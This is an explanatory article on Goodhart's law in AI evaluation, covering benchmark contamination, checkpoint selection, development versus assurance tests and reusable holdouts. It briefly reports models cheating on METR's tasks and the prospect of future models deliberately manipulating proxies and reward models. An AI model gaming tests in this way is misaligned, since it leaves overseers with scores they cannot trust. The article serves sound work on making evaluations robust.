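# Goodhart's law in AI evaluation: how tests become development targets and how to keep assurance tests separate

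## What do Goodhart's law, development evaluation and assurance evaluation mean?

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they try to raise it. In artificial intelligence, the measure is usually a test score. Companies test their AI models throughout development, partly to find out what to improve and partly to decide whether a model is safe to release. A test that works well for guiding improvements can become much less useful for deciding whether the model is safe.

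Suppose a team is building a chatbot and has 500 prompts that ask for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a poison. Every Monday the team runs the prompts through the newest version of the model, reads the unsafe answers and adjusts the training to fix them. The model handles 400 of the prompts safely in the first week and 495 three months later. The team then reports this 99% score to the executives who must decide whether to release the chatbot.

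The score was reported honestly, but two very different models could have produced it. A model that has learned to recognise dangerous requests in general would do about as well on 500 new prompts. If the model has instead learned to avoid the particular mistakes that the team kept finding, it might do hardly better on new prompts than it did in the first week. The executives cannot tell from the 99% which model they have, but they could find out by testing it on a second set of prompts that the team had never seen.

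### Where the law comes from

The economist Charles Goodhart advised the Bank of England on monetary policy from 1968 to 1985. Around 1970, he and a colleague, Andrew Crockett, estimated how much money people and firms in Britain would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the relationship looked quite stable, and that the Bank used it as one argument for lifting the direct credit controls that had applied to the main banks almost continuously since 1939. If the demand for money was predictable, the Bank could manage it through interest rates alone.

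The controls ended in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and broad money (roughly, cash plus bank deposits, including those that earn interest) grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the estimated relationship broke down within a couple of years. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy". Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the trouble to the change of rules itself. Banks were now free to compete, and they offered such high rates on large deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money to redeposit it. Narrow money, a smaller total that the Bank had not chosen as its main indicator, kept its old relationship throughout. Other developed countries had similar trouble in those years, and the relationship almost always broke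 down worst for the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

Goodhart joked about that pattern at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. He said "Goodhart's Law" was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Hartmann, Huang and Schoenmaker (2018), in *The Changing Fortunes of Central Banking*, quote a version that concerns only governments and suggest that it also applies to financial regulation.

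In a first-person account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He grants that the oil shock and the property boom would have upset some of the relationships he had observed anyway. He also describes how two groups can distort a measure. People subject to a target adjust their behaviour to meet it. The authorities who set the target want to show success, so they may also change their own behaviour or ignore manipulation they see. A company that writes a safety test, trains its model to pass and then publishes the score both sets the target and has to meet it.

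Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, had come to much the same view of public statistics. The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it tends to distort the activity it is meant to monitor. His paper, *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), came out the year after the Sydney conference, but he had presented a version in Hungary in May 1974. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) credits the two men with noticing the problem independently, Campbell first.

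One of Campbell's cases is close to AI testing. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on how much each pupil's test scores rose. An outside evaluator caught the contractors teaching the answers to specific items on the final test, and most people thought this was a scandal. Campbell added that people still debated whether a teacher could properly coach pupils on similar items from other tests.

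Most people quote Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern, an anthropologist, was writing about the spread of audits in British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997). FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* traces the sentence to a remark about examination performance. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, had already written that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Both versions are more absolute than Goodhart's original, which said that regularities tend to collapse. A target may therefore keep some of its value, and researchers can measure how much a particular AI test keeps.

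### Four ways for a score and its goal to part

Goodhart's law describes an outcome but explains little about its cause. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four causes, which often occur together. In each, someone has a goal they cannot observe directly, so they act on a proxy, a quantity that has so far risen and fallen with the goal.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because choosing the highest score selects partly for luck. Manheim and Garrabrant write the measure as the goal plus random error, M = G + noise, so a high M can come from a high G or from lucky noise. Suppose a team has twenty checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training. Their true rates of safe answers average 90%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and the test adds independent random error with the same standard deviation.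 If both follow a normal distribution, a checkpoint that scores M has an expected true rate of 90 + k(M − 90), where k is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between checkpoints, in this case one half. The highest-scoring checkpoint will typically score about 94%, and its true rate will on average be about 92%.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on theoretical problems in building AI agents, describes this variant as seemingly the easiest to beat, because one can use Bayes' rule to discount a high score, as the formula does. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that every inexact measure is subject to it. Both can be right, because a discount corrects the estimate but does not reveal which checkpoint was merely lucky. The right discount also depends on the kind of error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same simple model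 and finds only a very weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. The effect is much worse when very large errors are common enough (a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's). In that case, among the top scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when people push a measure beyond the range in which it was a good guide. Among ordinary chatbots, those that refuse more dangerous prompts may also have better judgement. But a model that refuses all of them may do so by rejecting anything that mentions a drug or a knife, including a nurse's question about a safe dose, so refusals no longer track judgement at that extreme. *Embedded Agency* notes that this failure is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because it appears suddenly and only under heavy optimisation.

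Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a proxy that is correlated with a goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from chatbot training. Developers often score answers with a reward model, a second AI model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. If longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are often long, the reward model may learn to favour length, and a chatbot trained to score well on it will then write longer answers that are no better.

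Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a story, which they treat as doubtful history, that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In AI testing, the second party may be the development team. If the team's bonus depends on the Monday score, it can add a filter that catches the wording of the 500 prompts without changing the model. The second party may also be the model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models in its experiments as too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, but calls it entirely plausible that later models will be able to.

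A fresh set of secret prompts helps more with some of these failures than with others. It corrects well for luck, because the random error that favoured the chosen checkpoint on the old prompts will not favour it on new ones. It also exposes a filter that depends on the old wording. But the model that refuses everything will pass both the known and secret sets if they contain only dangerous requests. To catch that model, testers also need to include harmless questions, whether or not they keep the test secret.

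### Training, validation and test data

Machine learning developers have long kept the data for a final test separate from the data they use to build a model. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the model does well on a set of examples called the training data. A model can do well on those examples by fitting their accidental patterns, then fail on others. This is called overfitting, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* treats it as an instance of Goodhart's law. Developers therefore set aside two more sets of examples. They use the validation data to make choices, such as how long to train or which checkpoint to keep. They use the test data at the end, ideally once, to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new examples.

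Developers need both validation and test data because of the regressional effect. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the best validation score has also selected for luck on the validation data, so that score is too high, and only data that played no part in the choice can correct it. Whether a set of examples is test data therefore depends on how people use it. The 500 prompts in the opening example began as test data but had become validation data by the second Monday, although nobody had changed them.

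Large language models make the routine even harder to follow. Developers usually compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks are public, and the models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, so a benchmark's questions and answers can end up in the training data. Researchers call this contamination. It resembles what the Texarkana contractors did, except that it can happen by accident.

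Contamination, where test items get into the training data, is a different problem from the Monday routine. The team in the example may never put any of its 500 prompts into the training data, so a search for them there would find nothing. But the team reads the failures, writes new training material about the weaknesses they show, and tests again, so the score is no longer independent of the model's development. A held-out test guards against both problems because its items are kept out of the training data and hidden from the people who shape the model.

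### Google DeepMind's two kinds of evaluation

In April 2024 Google DeepMind, the AI company that makes the Gemini models, published *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024), an account of how it had tested those models for safety. The paper distinguishes safety tests used to improve models from those used to improve decisions.

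Development evaluations give the people building a model regular signals about how each checkpoint performs in some area of the company's safety policy, such as child safety, hate speech or harassment. Developers may run them as often as they like to track progress, compare the model with similar ones and decide what to work on next. These tests are meant to be used as targets. Weidinger and colleagues argue that testing during training can shape a model more than testing just before release, when developers have already made most of their choices.

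Assurance evaluations are for the people who decide whether to release a model. Weidinger and colleagues describe them as "arm's-length" tests that take place before that decision, cover the most critical safety categories, and use prompts the development team cannot see. Their reasons for this design are data contamination and Goodhart's law. They warn that public benchmarks have a limited "shelf-life", because models may absorb them in training, and that making an evaluation fully open exposes it to both problems. They also want researchers to publish and criticise evaluation methods. A developer can allow this and still protect a test by publishing how it works but keeping its prompts private.

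Weidinger and colleagues use "assurance evaluations" to mean tests run by teams inside the company as part of the release process. These teams are at arm's length from the people who build the model, but they work for the same employer. Before the first Gemini release, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, a panel of senior staff, met to learn how to interpret the upcoming results. Outside organisations also tested the model, which Weidinger and colleagues count as a separate check on the internal work. Google DeepMind has kept the distinction between development and assurance evaluations for later models.

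The paper describes the design and the reasons for it but does not report how far Gemini's scores on the two kinds of test differed, so the case for the design rests on the general argument and on evidence from elsewhere. The definition keeps the prompts from the development team but does not specify how much the team may learn about the results. If the assurance testers describe every failure in detail, the team repairs each one, and the testers then run the same secret prompts again, the team is tuning the model to a fixed set of prompts, as in its Monday routine, even though it has never read them.

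## How does a test become a target if nobody trains on its questions?

The team with the Monday routine could raise its score without training on any of its test prompts, because it used each result to decide what to fix. Developers also use scores to choose which checkpoint to keep, what data to train on and how to run the test. Some of these decisions improve the skill the testers care about, some improve the model only on tests of that kind, and some raise the score without changing the model.

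### Keeping the best checkpoint

Suppose a model can correctly answer 80% of all the questions that a test's writers might have asked. The writers can ask only 500, so the model's score depends partly on which ones they happened to pick. The typical size of this chance error, called the standard error, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points.

Suppose a team gives those 500 questions to 20 checkpoints, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and keeps the one with the highest score. If the checkpoints' errors are independent, the highest score will on average be about 83.3%, which is 1.87 standard errors, or 3.3 points, too high. With 100 checkpoints, the average excess rises to 2.51 standard errors, or about 4.5 points. The team would appear to have made progress even though all the checkpoints are equally good.

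A longer test reduces the problem. With 50,000 questions, the highest-scoring of 100 equally good checkpoints would score only about 0.45 points too high. But some influential tests are short. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, has only 198, according to *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI. At that length, the highest-scoring of 20 equally good checkpoints would score about 5.3 points too high.

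In practice, checkpoints from one training run have correlated errors because they learned from much the same data and tend to miss the same questions. If the 500 questions happen to suit one checkpoint, they probably suit the others too, which raises all the scores without giving any checkpoint an advantage. Only luck that differs between checkpoints can affect which one wins. If every pair of checkpoints has errors with correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Two checkpoints with independent errors and 80% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. If they agree in this way on 95% instead, ρ is about 0.84, and the highest of 20 scores is only 1.3 points too high.

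Mania, Miller and colleagues (*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, 2019) measured this kind of agreement among 66 models built for ImageNet, a benchmark in which models label photographs. The average pair agreed on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if models of the same accuracy made independent errors. Agreement was also high among models produced by an automated search over training settings. Mania and colleagues offer this agreement as one reason popular benchmarks have stayed useful for longer than statistical theory suggested.

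These calculations assume that the team fixes its list of candidates before it sees any scores. A team that uses each score to decide what to try next can inflate its results faster, which is why even a hidden test becomes less reliable with reuse. Developers can also select among whole models. Some tried private variants on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena and published only the best.

### Fitting the training data to the test

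Before training a large model, a developer decides how much web text, computer code, mathematics and other material to include. One way is to train small models on different mixtures, run each on a set of benchmarks, and use the best-scoring mixture for the large model. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports that Google chose the mixture for its Gemma models this way, as did Meta for Llama 3. Even if the benchmark questions stay out of the training data, the mixture will favour whatever the benchmarks measure.

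Computer vision researchers did something similar when designing their models. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote that paper, describes the practice in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Researchers tried out designs on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, and then scaled up the promising ones for ImageNet. Popular models ranked in largely the same order on both benchmarks, although the practice could have produced designs that were good only at tiny pictures. Developing against a test can therefore bring improvements that carry over elsewhere.

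Developers can also write or buy training material that looks like the test. Language models do most of their learning in pretraining, a long first phase in which they learn to predict the next piece of text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo included examples of instructions and answers in pretraining. Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining data to look more like question-answering tasks.

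For agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks, the equivalent is a collection of practice tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The comparison covered identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a check can catch a copied or lightly reworded question, but a training task can pass it and still exercise the same skills in the same format as the benchmark. That resemblance may be why the task was included.

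### Choosing how to run the test

An agent's scaffold is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and passes the tools' results back to it. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, two models from 2025. The interface used to connect to the model can matter as much. The Chinese company MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 points between its own interface and the standard one.

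A developer may also leave some questions out. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure trouble. The omission may be innocent, but it could still raise the reported score. If a model scored 70% on the 477 problems and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full test would be about 67%.

Hardware settings alone can move coding scores by several points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models, according to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). ZenML's summary, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), reports that Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources and found a 6-point gap in scores between the most and the least generous. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra resources mainly prevented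 crashes unrelated to the model's ability. Beyond that, they helped agents solve problems they had previously failed. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench later followed Anthropic's method when they reset the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0.

A higher score from a better scaffold can be genuine. Customers will use the model with good tools, and someone testing for dangerous abilities would make a serious mistake by giving it bad ones. But comparing scores becomes a problem when each developer has tuned the setup for its own model. Epoch AI warns that customising the setup for each model risks "hill-climbing", which means repeatedly adjusting something to push up a score. It recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and the best available products for finding out what they can do. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research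 nonprofit, runs every model with the same simple scaffold.

On simple question-and-answer tests, trying several prompts may only give a developer more chances at a lucky score. Epoch AI tried several prompts and sampling settings with OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs with the same settings varied by about as much. A developer who tried all these prompts and settings and published the 80% would make the same mistake as the team that kept its luckiest checkpoint.

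When one AI model grades another, a prompt can raise the score by exploiting the grader's bias toward certain wording. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that identifies defects and explains its findings. A revised prompt led the system to use wording that its AI judge scored highly, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

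Testers must also decide what counts as a success. *The Automated Understudy*, in the newsletter Notes from the Circus, describes how the independent evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it dropped the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR published all three estimates and considered none of them robust, but a company with a product to sell could have published only the largest.

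### Why developers want higher scores

Developers usually release new models with a table comparing their scores with those of rivals. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says that the test became a standard metric in releases of leading models after its publication in August 2024. OpenAI also says that tracking progress in autonomous software engineering is an important part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A developer can therefore promote a model for the same ability that it monitors as a possible risk.

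Investors pay attention to test scores too. Hardt's essay notes that technology executives recite their company's result on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, in presentations to shareholders. A high score can also win publicity before anyone has checked it. The Decoder's article *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench and attracted wide attention in the first days after its release. The test environment had accidentally contained later versions of the software, and the model had read the repairs there.

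Academic researchers face similar pressure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes beating the best existing score on a relevant benchmark as the main way to justify a new machine learning method. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) trace many bad habits to the incentive to report a record result. They list 44 questionable practices that fall short of fraud, with an emphasis on tests of language models.

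A score can become a target inside a company even if nobody there is interested in publicity. Google DeepMind designed its development evaluations as targets, and a team that must reach a certain score before its model can move forward has a reason to work on whatever raises that score.

### What practice for the test did to the scores

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. This includes choosing data mixtures by benchmark score and adding practice questions, but not training on the test's own items. They consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but worry that some models get much more of it than others. A comparison of scores may then show which developer prepared better for the test rather than which built the better model.

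"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compares 56 language models with publicly available weights and 70 million to 70 billion parameters. It uses two tests, MMLU and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The paper splits the models at November 2023, because around then developers' technical reports began to mention practices that might amount to training on the test task. It then fits a curve relating each model's score to its pretraining computation, with a separate term for whether the model came after the split. For the same computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

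The newer models' higher scores could have meant that developers had learned to train models more efficiently. To check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same extra training before each test. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones much less. Afterwards, the gap between the two groups was about half a point on each test and no longer statistically significant.

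The developers of most of the newer models had not published their training data, so this evidence was indirect. The researchers tried to create the gap themselves. They took the older models, trained one copy of each on practice questions and left the other unchanged. The practised copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the real difference between old and new models. When the researchers then gave both copies the same further practice, the difference between the copies disappeared.

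Another experiment helps to separate practice from memorised answers. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag are tests of school science and common sense. Usually, the tester checks which of four answers the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. In this form, newer models had no significant advantage. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions as multiple choice, with labelled options, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. If they had memorised the answers, they should have done better in both forms. When the researchers removed the multiple-choice format from MMLU, the newer models' lead fell to less than a point. Much of their apparent advantage in knowledge was therefore skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

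The unequal preparation changed the models' apparent order as well as their scores. Before the extra practice, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2, while the Pythia models, whose training data probably contained little test-like material, did no better than guessing. After the extra practice, all three families improved with computation at about the same rate. The extra practice also reduced the apparent improvement since November 2023 in the best scores for a given amount of computation to about a sixth of its original size.

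The study covers models from 2024 and earlier, and its causal claim depends on assumptions about how old and new models otherwise differ. It also doesn't settle what counts as real progress. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems may be better at school mathematics, and a tutoring company would be right to prefer it. But a 19-point lead on GSM8K is not evidence that the model is better at reasoning in general.

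### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest giving all language models the same task-specific training before comparing them, as they did in their own experiment. They do not propose banning such training, because they doubt that anyone could detect or prevent it. They compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, more than two kilometres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not prohibit altitude training, and it became a standard way to prepare.

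In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) examined whether 24 benchmarks would rank 61 models in the same order if every model prepared for each test. Before testing a model on a benchmark, they trained it on practice data for that benchmark and used separate validation data to pick the best checkpoint. Average agreement between benchmarks, measured by Kendall's tau, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better in about 88% of cases, up from about 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

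The result fits Hardt's broader view of benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) reported that he considers them fundamentally broken but not beyond repair, and quoted his description of them as "the mistake that made machine learning". His essay explains that, according to statistical theory, researchers should have locked their test data away, but they put it on the internet, competed over it for years, and made progress anyway. Hardt thinks this worked because rankings carry over from one test to another much better than scores do. Even rankings are less reliable for language models, because each model has had a different amount of preparation for the test, so Hardt proposes giving them all equal practice.

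Recent evidence supports the idea that a ranking can stay much the same even when the scores change. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and repaired them. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their ranking hardly changed.

A reliable ranking is not enough for a release decision, though, because the safest of ten models can still be too dangerous to release. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* compares a benchmark that guides research to a compass, which only has to point in the right direction. A test used as a certificate has to justify trust in a particular system, so its score must be meaningful without comparison to other models.

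Equal preparation is also a poor fit for that decision. The tester has to train the model, which outsiders can rarely do freely with a company's private models. The method also measures what a model could do after more training, whereas the people deciding on release usually need to know how the model behaves as it is. If testers first trained every chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, they would no longer be testing the chatbot that the company planned to release. Zhang and colleagues accept that direct testing remains useful for judging a model that is ready to deploy.

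### Hiding which tasks will count

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who never sees the test questions but knows what kinds of task the test contains. It assumes that the developer wants the highest published score, while the evaluator wants the model to do well on every task that matters to society. The evaluator does not know all of those tasks, and the developer may know some that the evaluator does not. If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer gains nothing from working on any others, and so specialises in the listed ones. This happens even if each task's score is the model's true accuracy over every possible question of that type, so that neither contamination nor selecting a lucky result can inflate it.

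A small example, simplified from the simulation in the paper, shows how announcing a test's language can lower average skill. Suppose a developer can give its model a skill level *a* in English and *b* in Swahili, but has limited resources, so *a*² + *b*² cannot exceed 1. Society cares equally about both languages. If the evaluator announces an English test, the developer chooses *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and the average skill is 0.5. If the developer thinks the test is equally likely to be in either language, it does best with about 0.71 in each, and the average skill rises to 0.71.

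Truong and colleagues therefore propose that the evaluator keep its list of tasks private and draw from it at random. In the simplest version, the evaluator draws one task and publishes the model's score on it. The developer then does best by training for every task it thinks might appear, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. A developer that believes there might be a Swahili test can therefore have a reason to train for Swahili, even if the evaluator has no such test.

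The scheme depends heavily on that belief. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is at most 4*B* times the distance between the developer's expectations about the test and the real importance of each task. Here *B* is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to any task's score, and the distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Since the loss can never exceed *B*, the bound is informative only when the distance is below a quarter. A developer who correctly guesses that the evaluator has only English tests will go back to training for English. And if neither side has thought of a risk, random selection gives nobody a reason to prepare for it.

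A company that names the safety categories in an assurance evaluation but hides the prompts, as Google DeepMind did, protects against tuning to particular prompts. But its developers can still concentrate on the named categories and neglect a danger that isn't on the list.

Repeated testing makes it harder to keep the list of tasks secret. A single task gives a noisy score, so an evaluator will want to use several, but the developer learns more about the list from each task revealed. If there are 400 possible tasks and the evaluator reveals 8 in each round, then under the paper's assumptions the formal guarantee provides no assurance after about 17 rounds. Writing new questions for the same tasks does not help, because the developer has learned which tasks to expect.

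The evaluator can recover by continually looking for what its test leaves out, such as by collecting users' reports of failures or auditing the languages and skills the test covers, and adding the missing tasks. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds with tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and an evaluator that at first knew only half of the relevant skills. The developer's specialisation kept growing without corrections, but peaked and then declined when the evaluator made them. The results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely updated its list. Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks operate this way by default.

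However, updating a test quickly is hard. HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year. Truong and colleagues also acknowledge that private tests can make it harder for the public to check the evaluator.

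## How often can a hidden test be reused?

An evaluator can keep every question secret and still reveal information about them, because the scores depend on the questions. Suppose a team sends two versions of its model to an outside tester who holds 1,000 secret questions. Version A gets 812 right and version B gets 818, so the team keeps B and builds the next version from it. B may really be better, or it may just happen to suit these particular questions. Either way, the secret questions have influenced the model. After fifty such choices, luck may have raised the model's score well above what it would get on 1,000 new questions.

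### A limit on the damage

Statistical theory can set an upper limit on this luck if we know how many questions the test has and how much information the tester has revealed. Information is usually measured in bits, and one bit can record one yes-or-no answer.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a score on an unused test is likely to be from the model's true accuracy. It applies when the tester has drawn *n* questions at random from all the questions that matter and the team has chosen its model without any information about them. The probability that the score is off by more than ε is then at most 2e^(−2nε²).

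Now suppose the team has already seen *B* bits of results from the same test. Those results could have come out in at most 2^B ways. Ten pass/fail answers, for example, have 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences. The team may react differently to each sequence, but each one leads to a single next model. (If the team makes some choices at random, the argument applies separately to each possible outcome of those choices.) So the team could now submit at most 2^B different models, and in principle someone could have listed them all before the tester drew the questions.

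The chance that the test would mislead about at least one model on that list is at most the sum of the separate chances, or 2^B × 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small probability *d* and solving for ε gives the margin:

ε = √((B ln 2 + ln(2/d)) / (2n))

The current model's score is within ε of its true accuracy with probability at least 1 − *d*. The counting argument comes from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). The same six researchers began the formal study of the problem a year earlier in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014).

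The table gives the margin in percentage points for *d* = 0.05, which means the guarantee holds with 95% probability. An exact score on 1,000 questions can take 1,001 values, so it carries about 10 bits, while one on 10,000 questions carries about 13.

| What the team has already learned | Margin with 1,000 questions | Margin with 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Ten pass/fail answers | 7.3 | 2.3 |
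| Ten full scores | 19 | 6.9 |
| One report of which questions the model got right | 59 | 59 |

Ten full scores widen the margin much more than ten pass/fail answers. Rounding helps only a little. If the tester reports ten scores to the nearest percentage point, the margin on 1,000 questions is still about 16 points. A question-by-question report widens the margin so much because it reveals one bit per question. A longer test doesn't narrow the margin, because the report grows with it. Assurance testers who describe every failure to the development team therefore lose the guarantee almost at once, even if they never show anyone a prompt.

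The margin widens mostly because the team can react to the results. If the team had written down eleven models before seeing any scores, there would be only eleven possibilities to cover, and a margin of about 5.5 points would cover them all together. If it instead designs each model after seeing the previous full score, the margin for the eleventh is 19 points.

These margins are worst-case guarantees, not forecasts of how wrong a score will be. A score could be off by 19 points only if the team used nearly everything it had learned from the test results to raise its score on those particular questions without improving the model more generally. A team honestly trying to build a better model usually won't do this. The guarantee also covers only leakage through results. It fails if the questions get into the training data or are a poor sample of what the tester cares about.

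### Beating a leaderboard with random answers

Someone can exploit the scores without knowing anything about the subject. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on leaderboards like those run by Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. Competitors receive test examples without the correct labels and submit their predicted labels. Kaggle scores each submission on a secret part of the test and, at the time of the paper, reported the result to about five decimal places.

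Suppose the secret part has 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and an attacker submits 100 lists of random answers. About half of the lists will score above 50% by luck, and those will average about 51.3%. The attacker keeps them and builds a final list by taking a majority vote on each question. Each kept list is right slightly more than half the time, and voting combines these small advantages into a larger one. The final list will score about 57%, although the attacker would still get only 50% on new questions. With 1,000 random lists, the final score rises to about 71%.

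In general, the false gain grows roughly as √(k/n), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of secret labels. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the leaderboard. The attacker did not need to know which ones counted. The leaderboard score became badly inflated as the attacker made more submissions, but the attacker's final list of guesses did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels.

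An honest analyst can get a similar result by accident. In an experiment by Dwork and colleagues, the analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples (data set aside for testing). Each example had 10,000 numerical attributes and a label that was in effect a coin flip, so no method could predict the labels of new examples more than half the time. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into one classifier. The classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on the same holdout. Many textbooks would recommend confirming a pattern on separate data, as this analyst did, but the mistake was to reuse that data for the final test.

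### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that stands between the developer and the holdout data. The developer can study the training data freely but can learn about the holdout only by asking the algorithm questions, such as how accurate a new model is. It handles each question as follows:

1. It computes the answer on the training data and on the holdout.
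2. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training answer. The developer learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with a small random error added, and takes one from a fixed "overfitting budget".
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds random noise to the threshold. Together, the two kinds of noise ensure that replacing any one holdout example would barely change the probability of any answer. Researchers first developed this property, called differential privacy, to protect people whose records are in a database. Here it prevents a developer from tailoring a model to the holdout examples, because the developer can learn almost nothing about any single one.

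The guarantee is that, with high probability, every answer will be within a chosen error τ of the truth until the developer has used up the budget. The developer uses some of the budget each time they turn out to be wrong. The required number of holdout examples grows with the logarithm of the number of questions and roughly with the square root of the budget, so going from a thousand questions to a million requires at most about twice as many examples.

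SparseValidate, a simpler relative of the algorithm, shows why. It answers only "pass" or "fail" and stops after a fixed number of failures. A hundred unrestricted pass/fail answers carry 100 bits, which gives a margin of 19 points on 1,000 questions. If the tester stops after three failures, only 166,751 sequences of answers are possible, or about 17 bits, and the margin falls to 8.9 points. A long run of passes reveals little because each pass confirms what the developer expected.

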